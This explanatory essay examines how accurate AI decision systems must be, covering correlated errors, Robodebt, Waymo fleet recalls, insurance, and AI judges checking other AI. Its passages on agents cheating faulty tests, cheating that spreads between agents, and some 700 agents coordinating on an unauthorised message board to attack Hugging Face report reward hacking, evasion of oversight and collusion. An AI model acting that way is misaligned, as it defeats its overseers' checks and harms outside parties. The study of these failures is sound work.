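A strict standard can be worth the delay if the supplier would not improve the system without it. Suppose the benefits office can install the system with 4% residual error now, or wait three years for one with 2.5%. If it can install the first system and upgrade later, waiting gains nothing. But suppose the supplier will stop improving the system once it has the contract. Installing it now avoids 1,000 errors a year. Waiting avoids none for three years and then 2,500 a year, so beyond five years it avoids more errors in total.

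The risk of public anger is also a practical reason for caution, even if the anger is unreasonable. Kalra thinks a backlash against a crash by even a relatively safe self-driving car could halt the industry, and that the right threshold is probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. *The AI Double Standard* (2024), an experimental study, gives some support to this fear. It found that one AI agent's immoral act affected people's moral judgements of AIs in general more than one person's immoral act affected their judgements of humans in general.

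### Reasons to ask for more

A machine that makes fewer errors overall can still leave some people worse off. Suppose a tenth of drivers cause half of all fatal crashes. The other nine-tenths then cause them at a little over half the average rate. A self-driving car that is only 10% safer than the average driver would cause fatal crashes about 60% more often than these careful drivers do. They could reasonably refuse to switch, even if the cars would make the country as a whole safer.

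Savings raise a similar problem. Mainz and colleagues imagine a hospital that accepts slightly less accurate diagnosis of stomach cancer and uses the savings to treat broken ankles. Many philosophers would object even if the total benefit went up, because the hospital would be putting a few patients' lives at risk so that many others could recover a little better.

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, describe a court choosing a tool to predict which defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. Option A is fairly accurate overall but more often exaggerates the risk from Black and male defendants. Option B treats the groups equally but makes slightly more errors in every group. Option C avoids both problems by using more sensitive personal data. Bambauer and Zarsky complain that critics often attack a tool for one failing without asking what problems fixing it would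 create, or whether judges do worse without the tool. Where the law sets no priority, they would call a tool fair enough if its developers weighed these trade-offs deliberately.

So concern about who bears the errors can support a demand for fewer errors, but only for the people who would otherwise lose out. Meeting that demand may mean more errors overall, as Option B shows. The demand applies equally to clerks, so if they make more mistakes on applications from second-language speakers, the office should fix that too.

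It can be consistent to allow a machine fewer errors than a person if its errors are harder to contest. Suppose clerks get 5% of claims wrong and appeals correct 40% of those errors, which leaves 3% of claims wrong. If an AI system gives such poor explanations that appeals correct only 10% of its errors, it can get no more than about 3.3% of claims wrong to leave the same 3%. The stricter limit on the machine follows from treating the two alike, because claimants are harmed by the errors that remain after appeal.

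The office could instead have the system record the facts and rules behind each decision and send them to the claimant. If appeals then work as well as they do against clerks, the system's error rate need not be lower than the clerks'. Explanations may also matter for their own sake, because a family whose claim the office correctly refused is still owed a reason, and a lower error rate would not give them one.

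When a clerk makes a mistake, somebody can apologise, correct it and learn from it. Lenskjold et al. suspect that we forgive colleagues partly because we like them and have dealt with them before, and that an AI system has built up no such goodwill. Liking someone is a poor reason to accept more errors from them, but it is reasonable to want a person who must respond when things go wrong. An AI system that errs half as often as a clerk still leaves some families with the wrong amount of food money, and they need someone with the authority to correct it. This is a reason to give a named official the duty to correct errors, rather than to require a lower error rate.

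### Which people should a machine have to beat?

Specialists disagree about how good an AI system has to be. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% of respondents said AI used for screening should outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% said the same of AI that supports a diagnosis. About a fifth of the radiologists and dermatologists wanted screening AI to beat the best specialist, compared with a tenth of the ophthalmologists. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said the error rate of AI must match that of the best-performing dermatologist.

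This benchmark is flawed because the best specialist cannot see every patient. If a hospital rejects a system because it is less accurate than she is, most of its patients will see someone else, who may be less accurate than the system. Mainz and colleagues propose comparing AI with the best person reasonably available for the decision, who will often be the person the system would replace. This seems right, and it can be a stricter standard than matching the average professional. If a hospital has a good specialist on duty, it should not replace her with a system that is only better than average.

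The people an AI system might replace can increasingly use AI themselves. Suppose clerks alone get 5% of claims wrong, the AI system alone gets 4% wrong, and clerks using the system get 3% wrong. The system alone makes fewer errors than clerks alone, but an office that removes its clerks gives up the most accurate option. Comparing the system with clerks who use it therefore supports requiring fewer errors than people make unaided. This standard is consistent, because clerks working without the system would fail it too.

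An office would have to measure whether a clerk and the system together do better, since the clerk may accept the system's mistakes or overrule its correct answers. It would also have to pay the clerks. With 100,000 claims a year and an average cost of $300 per error, cutting the error rate from 4% to 3% would save $300,000 a year, enough to pay only a few clerks. In a hospital, where an error can kill a patient, the same improvement could easily be worth the extra staff.

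## What happens when every copy of a system makes the same mistake?

Two workforces with the same error rate may not be equally risky, because they can differ a great deal in how many errors they make at once. Suppose an office's clerks and its AI system each get 1% of claims wrong. A hundred copies of the AI system run the same model on the same instructions, so a form that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest. A hundred clerks are less likely to make the same mistake together, because their habits and bad days differ.

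### The arithmetic of a shared defect

An office that makes 100,000 decisions a year, with a 1% chance of error in each, will average 1,000 errors a year. If the errors are independent, the total hardly varies. Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is about 31, so in 19 years out of 20 the office will make between about 940 and 1,060 errors.

Now suppose the system normally makes no errors, but each year there is a 1% chance of a defect that makes every decision wrong. The average is still 1,000 errors a year, but the standard deviation is about 9,950. This is an extreme case of common-cause failure, in which one shared defect causes many failures at once.

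Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. The spread depends on the correlation between errors, which statisticians write as ρ (rho). It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when all the decisions are right or wrong together. For N decisions, each with a chance p of being wrong and with the same correlation between every pair:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The part before the square brackets is what the variance would be if errors were independent, and the rest comes from pairs of decisions. Each pair adds very little, but 100,000 decisions make about five billion pairs.

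| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that a second decision is wrong if the first is | Standard deviation of yearly errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31 |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 316 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 995 |
| 1 | 100% | 9,950 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any two cases, yet it multiplies the spread in the number of errors about 32 times. If an office decides ten million claims and its errors are independent, the standard deviation of the number of errors is only 0.3% of the average. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about as large as the average, however many claims the office decides.

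The spread of errors matters if each error costs more when many happen in the same year. At a constant $300 per error, the average cost is $300,000 a year in both of the first two examples. But suppose every affected family appeals and the appeals staff can correct 3,000 errors a year. They can correct all the independent errors. In the year of the shared defect, they correct 3,000 and leave 97,000 families with the wrong decision, an average of 970 uncorrected errors a year. Both systems started with the same error rate, but appeals reduce it to almost zero when errors are independent and leave it at nearly 1% when they are shared.

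A clean record is also less reassuring when every copy shares the same errors. Over ten years, there is about a 90% chance that the defect never appears, in which case the office would think its system was flawless.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated process called Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Entitlement depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but tax records covered longer periods, often a year, so the process spread the recorded income evenly over the fortnights. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year and claimed benefits only in the second half would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight and failed to report it while claiming. Unless the student could show otherwise, the government demanded money back.

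When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

MiDAS, the Michigan system behind the false accusations of unemployment fraud, made many of its findings without human review. Claimants who sued alleged that it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, a mistake similar to Robodebt's. A clerk who did this would wrong people in one caseload, but an automated system can wrong everyone with irregular earnings.

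Robodebt did simple arithmetic and needed no AI model. Its central error was a rule that people had chosen, so it is evidence about automation at scale rather than about the reliability of AI.

### Fleets that fail together

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car could also ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion in some places.

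In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest staff retrieved it. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog. The disruption was still serious. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes a city hearing where a video showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind stationary Waymos.

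In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, called this an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. Stopping to ask for help is a sensible precaution for a single car, but hundreds of cars relied on the same team, which could keep up only when few of them needed help at once. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to untangle if the remote helpers treat each car as independent.

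Waymo's cars have also shared software faults. The company recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 because they might pass a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. Police had counted at least 20 violations, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The cars had received new software between 5 and 17 November, but Austin school officials reported at least three more incidents after that (The Washington Times, 2025). The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, later opened an investigation that includes an incident in January.

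Closed freeway lanes caused a similar problem. Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026 after at least 13 had driven into highway construction zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered the same closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California banned Waymo from its freeways six days later. The state said that cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective action (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

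Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. The recall that followed covers the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and the interim remedy is to keep them off freeways. Rivers also mentions Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The cars may be much safer than people on an average trip and still share a weakness that appears whenever one meets a certain kind of road closure.

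A fault can also stop many cars at once. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on the roads in Wuhan, China, and the police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). China then stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports, so the outage also affected Baidu's competitors.

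### When the same person loses every time

Shared errors can also affect the same people repeatedly. An applicant rejected by one careless recruiter can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if every employer's software ranks applicants in much the same way.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated up to 20 firms that all offered the same job. Each firm used a language model to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, an applicant's chance of getting no interview from 20 firms would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview, which is roughly the result that five or six firms with independent rankings would have produced. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same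 quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would have got no interview.

The 20% may include unsuitable applicants whom good human recruiters would all have rejected too, so it doesn't measure how many people the models wrongly excluded. But Kim and colleagues also compared models on questions with known answers. On one set, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies. The models in the hiring simulation date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

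In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got better matches, because popular applicants received several offers and could choose between them. The firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest models, even though these agreed with each other more than randomly chosen models did. Variety therefore has some value, but a firm may gain more from a better model.

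### How errors spread between agents

Agents can also pick up mistakes from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on agents that cheat to pass an automated check. The agents had to solve programming problems that each had one faulty test. They cheated if they wrote code to pass this test, which their instructions forbade. The honest options were to submit correct code that failed the test or to report the fault.

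When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw in the record that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated. An office that tested one agent at a time would have badly underestimated how often agents in a team would cheat.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. The simple formula for residual error assumes that an error does no further harm once a check catches it, which is wrong if other agents can see the rejected work and copy it.

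Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network cheated from the start. Without warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share that cheated reached only 12%.

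Some results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The study is therefore good evidence that cheating can spread between agents, but weaker evidence of how often it would start in ordinary work.

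The July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face began with a shared cause and then spread. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

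These 700 were most of the agents on the board but a small minority of those launched. The figures are estimates, because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and those agents were often unreliable. Even so, nobody could have predicted an attack on this scale by multiplying the small chances that isolated agents would each decide to attack. Once the agents could communicate, they assigned each other work and achieved things none could have alone.

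OpenAI ran all of these agents and could, in principle, have stopped them. But Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls cover.

### Why insurers worry about shared errors

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 this year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $1 million, so $14 million would almost certainly cover the claims. If all the customers use the same AI model and the 1% is the chance that this model fails, the insurer will probably pay nothing, but it could owe $1 billion. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs a much larger reserve to cover the claims if the model fails.

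Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one company, but struggle to price a mistake by an AI provider that causes losses at thousands of companies at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses his remarks.

Some insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to adopt exclusions for generative AI written by Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including those that cover company directors and professional errors.

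Despite the exclusions, insurers say they cover many AI-related threats. Leung and colleagues compared 55 such threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the combinations. They claimed to cover the threat in about 53% of these and excluded it in about 20%, while coverage in the rest was unclear. The researchers worked mainly from public descriptions rather than signed contracts, so insurers may pay out less often than this suggests. The researchers also found no public product that covered the combined losses of many customers when one AI provider fails.

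They argue that this risk fails two tests of insurability, because the losses are not independent and a premium large enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would pay. Companies can already reduce the risk by arranging a second AI provider, though Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that this will help less if the two providers' models make the same mistakes. Industries could also form mutual insurance pools. Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, but nobody has agreed on what event should trigger a payout. As a last resort, a government could cover the most extreme losses, as the United States does for terrorism.

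### Are shared errors easier to put right?

One advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can repair every copy. In April 2026, before it began a recall over flooded roads, Waymo applied an interim software fix to nearly 3,800 cars more quickly than any taxi company could retrain that many drivers. Waymo could do so at once because it owned the whole fleet, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

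However, a correction can fail. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the November update and kept entering closed lanes after the June recall. An update sent to every copy can also introduce a new defect in all of them, so it is safer to try it on a few copies first.

Shared errors may be easier to find as well. If a defect makes every case wrong, auditing one case is enough to reveal it. If it affects one case in a hundred, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. The same sample would also catch some of the clerks' scattered errors, but an auditor who finds one of them learns little about where the others are. Once an auditor understands a shared defect, the office can search its records for every case with the same features and compensate the people affected.

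Because the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used one unlawful method, income averaging, for so many debts, claimants could challenge them together in a class action. The error was also easy to find. According to the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, tribunal decisions from 2017 had already rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. But the government neither appealed those decisions nor acted on them, and it kept using the method until late 2019.

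People in institutions also make the same mistakes as each other. Clerks use the same manual and attend the same training, and Robodebt's averaging rule came from people. Vaid points out that people are also more likely to break a rule after they see others break it. Comparing an AI system with clerks whose errors are completely independent would therefore be unfair. Even a correlation of 0.001 between clerks' errors would make the yearly total of errors vary ten times as much as it would if their errors were independent.

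An office can check its own records to see whether error rates vary more between months or branches than they would if mistakes were independent, then run the same check on the AI system. The system's mistakes will often be more correlated, because copies of one model tend to read an ambiguous sentence the same way, while two clerks may read it differently. But past records may not show a rare defect that affects everything, so the office also needs to limit how many decisions the system can make before someone examines a sample. Letting one clerk decide every claim in the country without such a limit would be just as reckless, so this is not a double standard.

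## Can one AI system check another?

An office that cannot afford to have people review every decision might use a second AI system instead. The second system is cheap and fast, but it may make the same mistakes as the first and so fail to catch them. Agreement between the two therefore doesn't show that a decision is correct.

*False agreement* happens when two judges accept the same false claim, such as "this household qualifies for food aid" when it does not.

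### How much agreement proves

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often false agreement occurs. If the first judge accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and their errors are independent, then both accept a share p₁p₂ of those claims.

If the errors are not independent, we have to add their covariance, which is the amount by which the two errors coincide more often than chance predicts. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the standard deviation of each error, and an error with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Multiplying back gives:

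false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ compares two judges on the same case. In the earlier calculation of yearly errors, it compared two decisions by one system.

Suppose 1,000 households apply that do not qualify. The first system wrongly approves 10% of them and the second wrongly approves 5%.

| Correlation (ρ) | Applications that both wrongly approve | Share of the first system's errors that the second catches |
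|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (0.5%) | 95% |
| 0.25 | 21 (2.1%) | 79% |
| 0.69, the highest possible | 50 (5%) | 50% |

False agreement cannot exceed 5%, because the second system, the more accurate of the two, wrongly approves only 5% of bad applications. A manager who tested that system alone might expect it to catch 95% of the first system's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.25, it catches 79%, so about four times as many errors get through as the manager expected. The same formula covers wrongful denials if p₁ and p₂ are the shares of eligible households that each system turns away.

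### Do different models make different mistakes?

Measured correlations between models' errors are well above zero. The 60% agreement on wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found, mentioned in the last section, is an average over pairs of 71 models that answered about 14,000 questions. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

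Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Shared errors distort the marks when one model grades another. Without an answer key, a model will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, and a right answer as wrong if it would have answered differently. Kim and colleagues found that models overrated the accuracy of weaker models and underrated that of stronger ones.

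Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of the nine, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

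Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The nine judges date from 2024, so the exact figures may be out of date, but the trend suggests that newer models will not solve the problem just by being more capable.

### Why accuracy can matter more than variety

The obvious remedy is a reviewer from a different family of models, which usually means a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 models from five families judge the same statements from five datasets. Their main comparison used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true.

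With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of the false statements. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

The formula shows why the benefit was so small. Two of the families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, so Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison without them. With the first kind of probe, the overlap expected by chance, p₁p₂, was 4.9% within families and 5.1% across them, while the part due to correlation was 4.9% within and 3.8% across. Pairing models from different families therefore reduced false agreement by about one percentage point, whereas false agreement between individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to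 29%.

Better accuracy reduces both parts of the formula. If ρ is 0.36 in the food-aid example, about 29 of the 1,000 bad applications get past both systems. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 22. Halving both systems' error rates while keeping ρ at 0.36 lowers it to about 13.

Gorbett and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared the probes with the models' written answers. The probes had less false agreement, 9.1% against 13.3%, almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated. (The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers had trained the probes on statements with known answers.)

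An office that picks an unusual but less accurate reviewer could therefore accept more of the first system's errors. Picking the most accurate reviewer isn't enough either, since the most accurate models tend to share the most errors. The safest approach is to test each candidate on past cases with known outcomes and count how many of the first system's errors it accepts.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

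Some errors that two models share can be detected even in new cases, where the outcome is unknown. Gorbett and colleagues pair each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that labels both true must be wrong about one of them. If two models each label both true, they share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which statement is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for the share on which the models agree on a wrong answer.

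In a hypothetical set of 100 such pairs, both models accept the false statement in ten. In six of the ten, both also accept the true statement, so the test reveals six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true statement. If both reject it, their answers are consistent and look exactly like correct ones.

After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in written answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, the figure was as low as 5%. A system that has learned to answer consistently will rarely fail the test, even if it is often wrong.

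A benefits office could ask both systems whether a household's income is above the limit and, separately, whether it is at or below it. Any contradictions they share would prove that something is wrong, but finding none would prove very little.

The office would still need a way to choose which agreed cases to review. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to take the statements that both probes accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. On the measure of discrimination described earlier, where 50% is no better than chance, the detector scored about 82% on datasets like those it had trained on, but only 64% to 66% on new ones. An office would probably have to train such a detector on its own cases, and should also audit some agreed cases at random.

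### What a panel of judges is worth

If one reviewer is not enough, an office might ask several and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this adds. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging n independent votes divides their variance by n. A correlation of ρ between votes multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the same factor that widened the spread of yearly errors in the last section. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative, as measured by variance. That number is n when ρ is 0 and falls to one when ρ is 1.

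In Kohli's panel, nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise that number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

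The majority verdict of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that a majority of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94%. On two similar tests, the panel did worse than its best member. Even unanimity was weak evidence, since the judges were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items on which they all agreed, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

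Some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of the items. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on another test, where the right answers were clearer. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. People share errors too, but apparently fewer. Kohli roughly estimated that ten human opinions were worth four to six votes.

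A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a different combination of model and instructions, to check labels for online shopping data. By the same formula, they counted as only about 2.6 votes, but the panel outperformed each of them. Judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than rewording the instructions. In Kohli's panel, family made much less difference, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. An office can't assume either result will hold for its own work, and it needs cases with known answers to find out whether its best judge would do better alone.

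### Redundancy before AI

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine can be far more reliable than any of its components if it duplicates them and takes majority votes, provided that each component fails rarely enough and the failures are independent. For example, if three components each fail independently 1% of the time, two or more will fail together only about 0.03% of the time.

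Redundancy works well for hardware that wears out, because identical parts usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that it does not automatically work for software, where failures come from design faults. Three copies of a program have the same faults, so an input that makes one fail will make the others fail too.

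In *N-version programming*, separate teams write different programs from one specification to try to avoid this problem. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method assumes that teams working separately will make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and the researchers then ran it on a million more.

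Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 each passed more than 99% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Even if each of the 27 had failed on 1% of the tests, which is worse than any of them did, the chance of eight independent failures on the same test, at least once in a million tests, would have been about one in 5,000.

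Knight and Leveson suspected that people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts gave them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Further work by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor differences in how the teams work would do little to prevent shared failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently.

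A second program can still be useful. Knight and Leveson describe a pair of programs that controlled the wing flaps on the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right. A benefits office can similarly send every disagreement to a caseworker, but this won't catch errors that both systems share.

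The other objection to N-version programming used to be cost, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. AI has made code much cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions again. But if all the versions come from one model, or from several models with similar weaknesses, there is even less reason than in 1986 to expect independent mistakes.

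### When voting works

Voting among copies of a single model can nonetheless work extremely well on some tasks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes, and a single mistake would spoil the solution.

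The researchers gave each move to a fresh agent, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. They asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If a single attempt is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong attempts give the same answer:

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

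If p is 99.9% and an answer needs a lead of two votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, so the system would still make about one mistake on average over the whole puzzle. With a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, and the chance of any mistake falls to about 0.1%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and completed the puzzle without an error.

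Several features of the task made this possible. The researchers supplied a correct strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. Each step was tiny and had one right answer, which made it easy to tell whether two votes matched. The right answer was also the one the agents were most likely to give at every step. If a wrong answer had been more likely, extra votes would have made the mistake more certain.

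Above all, the model rarely got the same step wrong twice. When the researchers ran it twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times. A few steps in the full puzzle were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong roughly one time in ten. Discarding these answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

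So voting removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but not mistakes the model makes every time. The judges in Kohli's panel mostly made the second kind. CoworkerBench suggests that agents make both kinds in office work, since its best agent failed some tasks in one attempt out of three and others in all three.

Few office tasks resemble the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Calculating a benefit from agreed figures does, but an ordinary program can do that, just as it can solve the puzzle. Deciding whether two adults who share a flat count as one household is harder to divide into small steps with definite answers. Meyerson and colleagues say it is not yet clear which kinds of task will be hard to break up in this way. Voting on the steps also cannot correct a bad strategy. If agents had voted on each of Robodebt's calculations, they would have got the arithmetic right, but the debts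 would still have been unlawful.

### How much work to check at once

When an agent plans a series of actions, a second model can review the plan before the agent acts. Reviewing more actions at a time costs less per action and gives the reviewer more context. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested whether it also improves the reviews.

They took correct plans for two kinds of work, retail customer service and tasks that involve several apps, and made a faulty twin of each by changing one action. In one faulty plan, for example, the agent would cancel an order belonging to a different customer. Six models then reviewed both versions in stretches of one, two, three, five or eight actions. These are the results for two of the models on the retail plans:

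| Actions per review | Llama 3.3 70B: faulty plans rejected | Llama 3.3 70B: good plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: faulty plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | 99% | 3% |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 100% | 19% |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The reviewers rejected more of the faulty plans in longer reviews because they had begun to reject almost everything. Han and colleagues scored each model by subtracting the share of good plans it rejected from the share of faulty plans it rejected. All six models scored best when reviewing one or two actions at a time, in both kinds of work.

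The main reason was that the reviewer lacked information. If an agent plans to look up an order and then refund it, the reviewer sees the plan before the lookup has happened and can't tell whether the refund is right. When the researchers supplied the results of the earlier steps, the Llama model rejected 29% of the good eight-action plans instead of 94%. In real use, those results don't exist until the agent has taken the steps, which is a good reason to review a few steps at a time.

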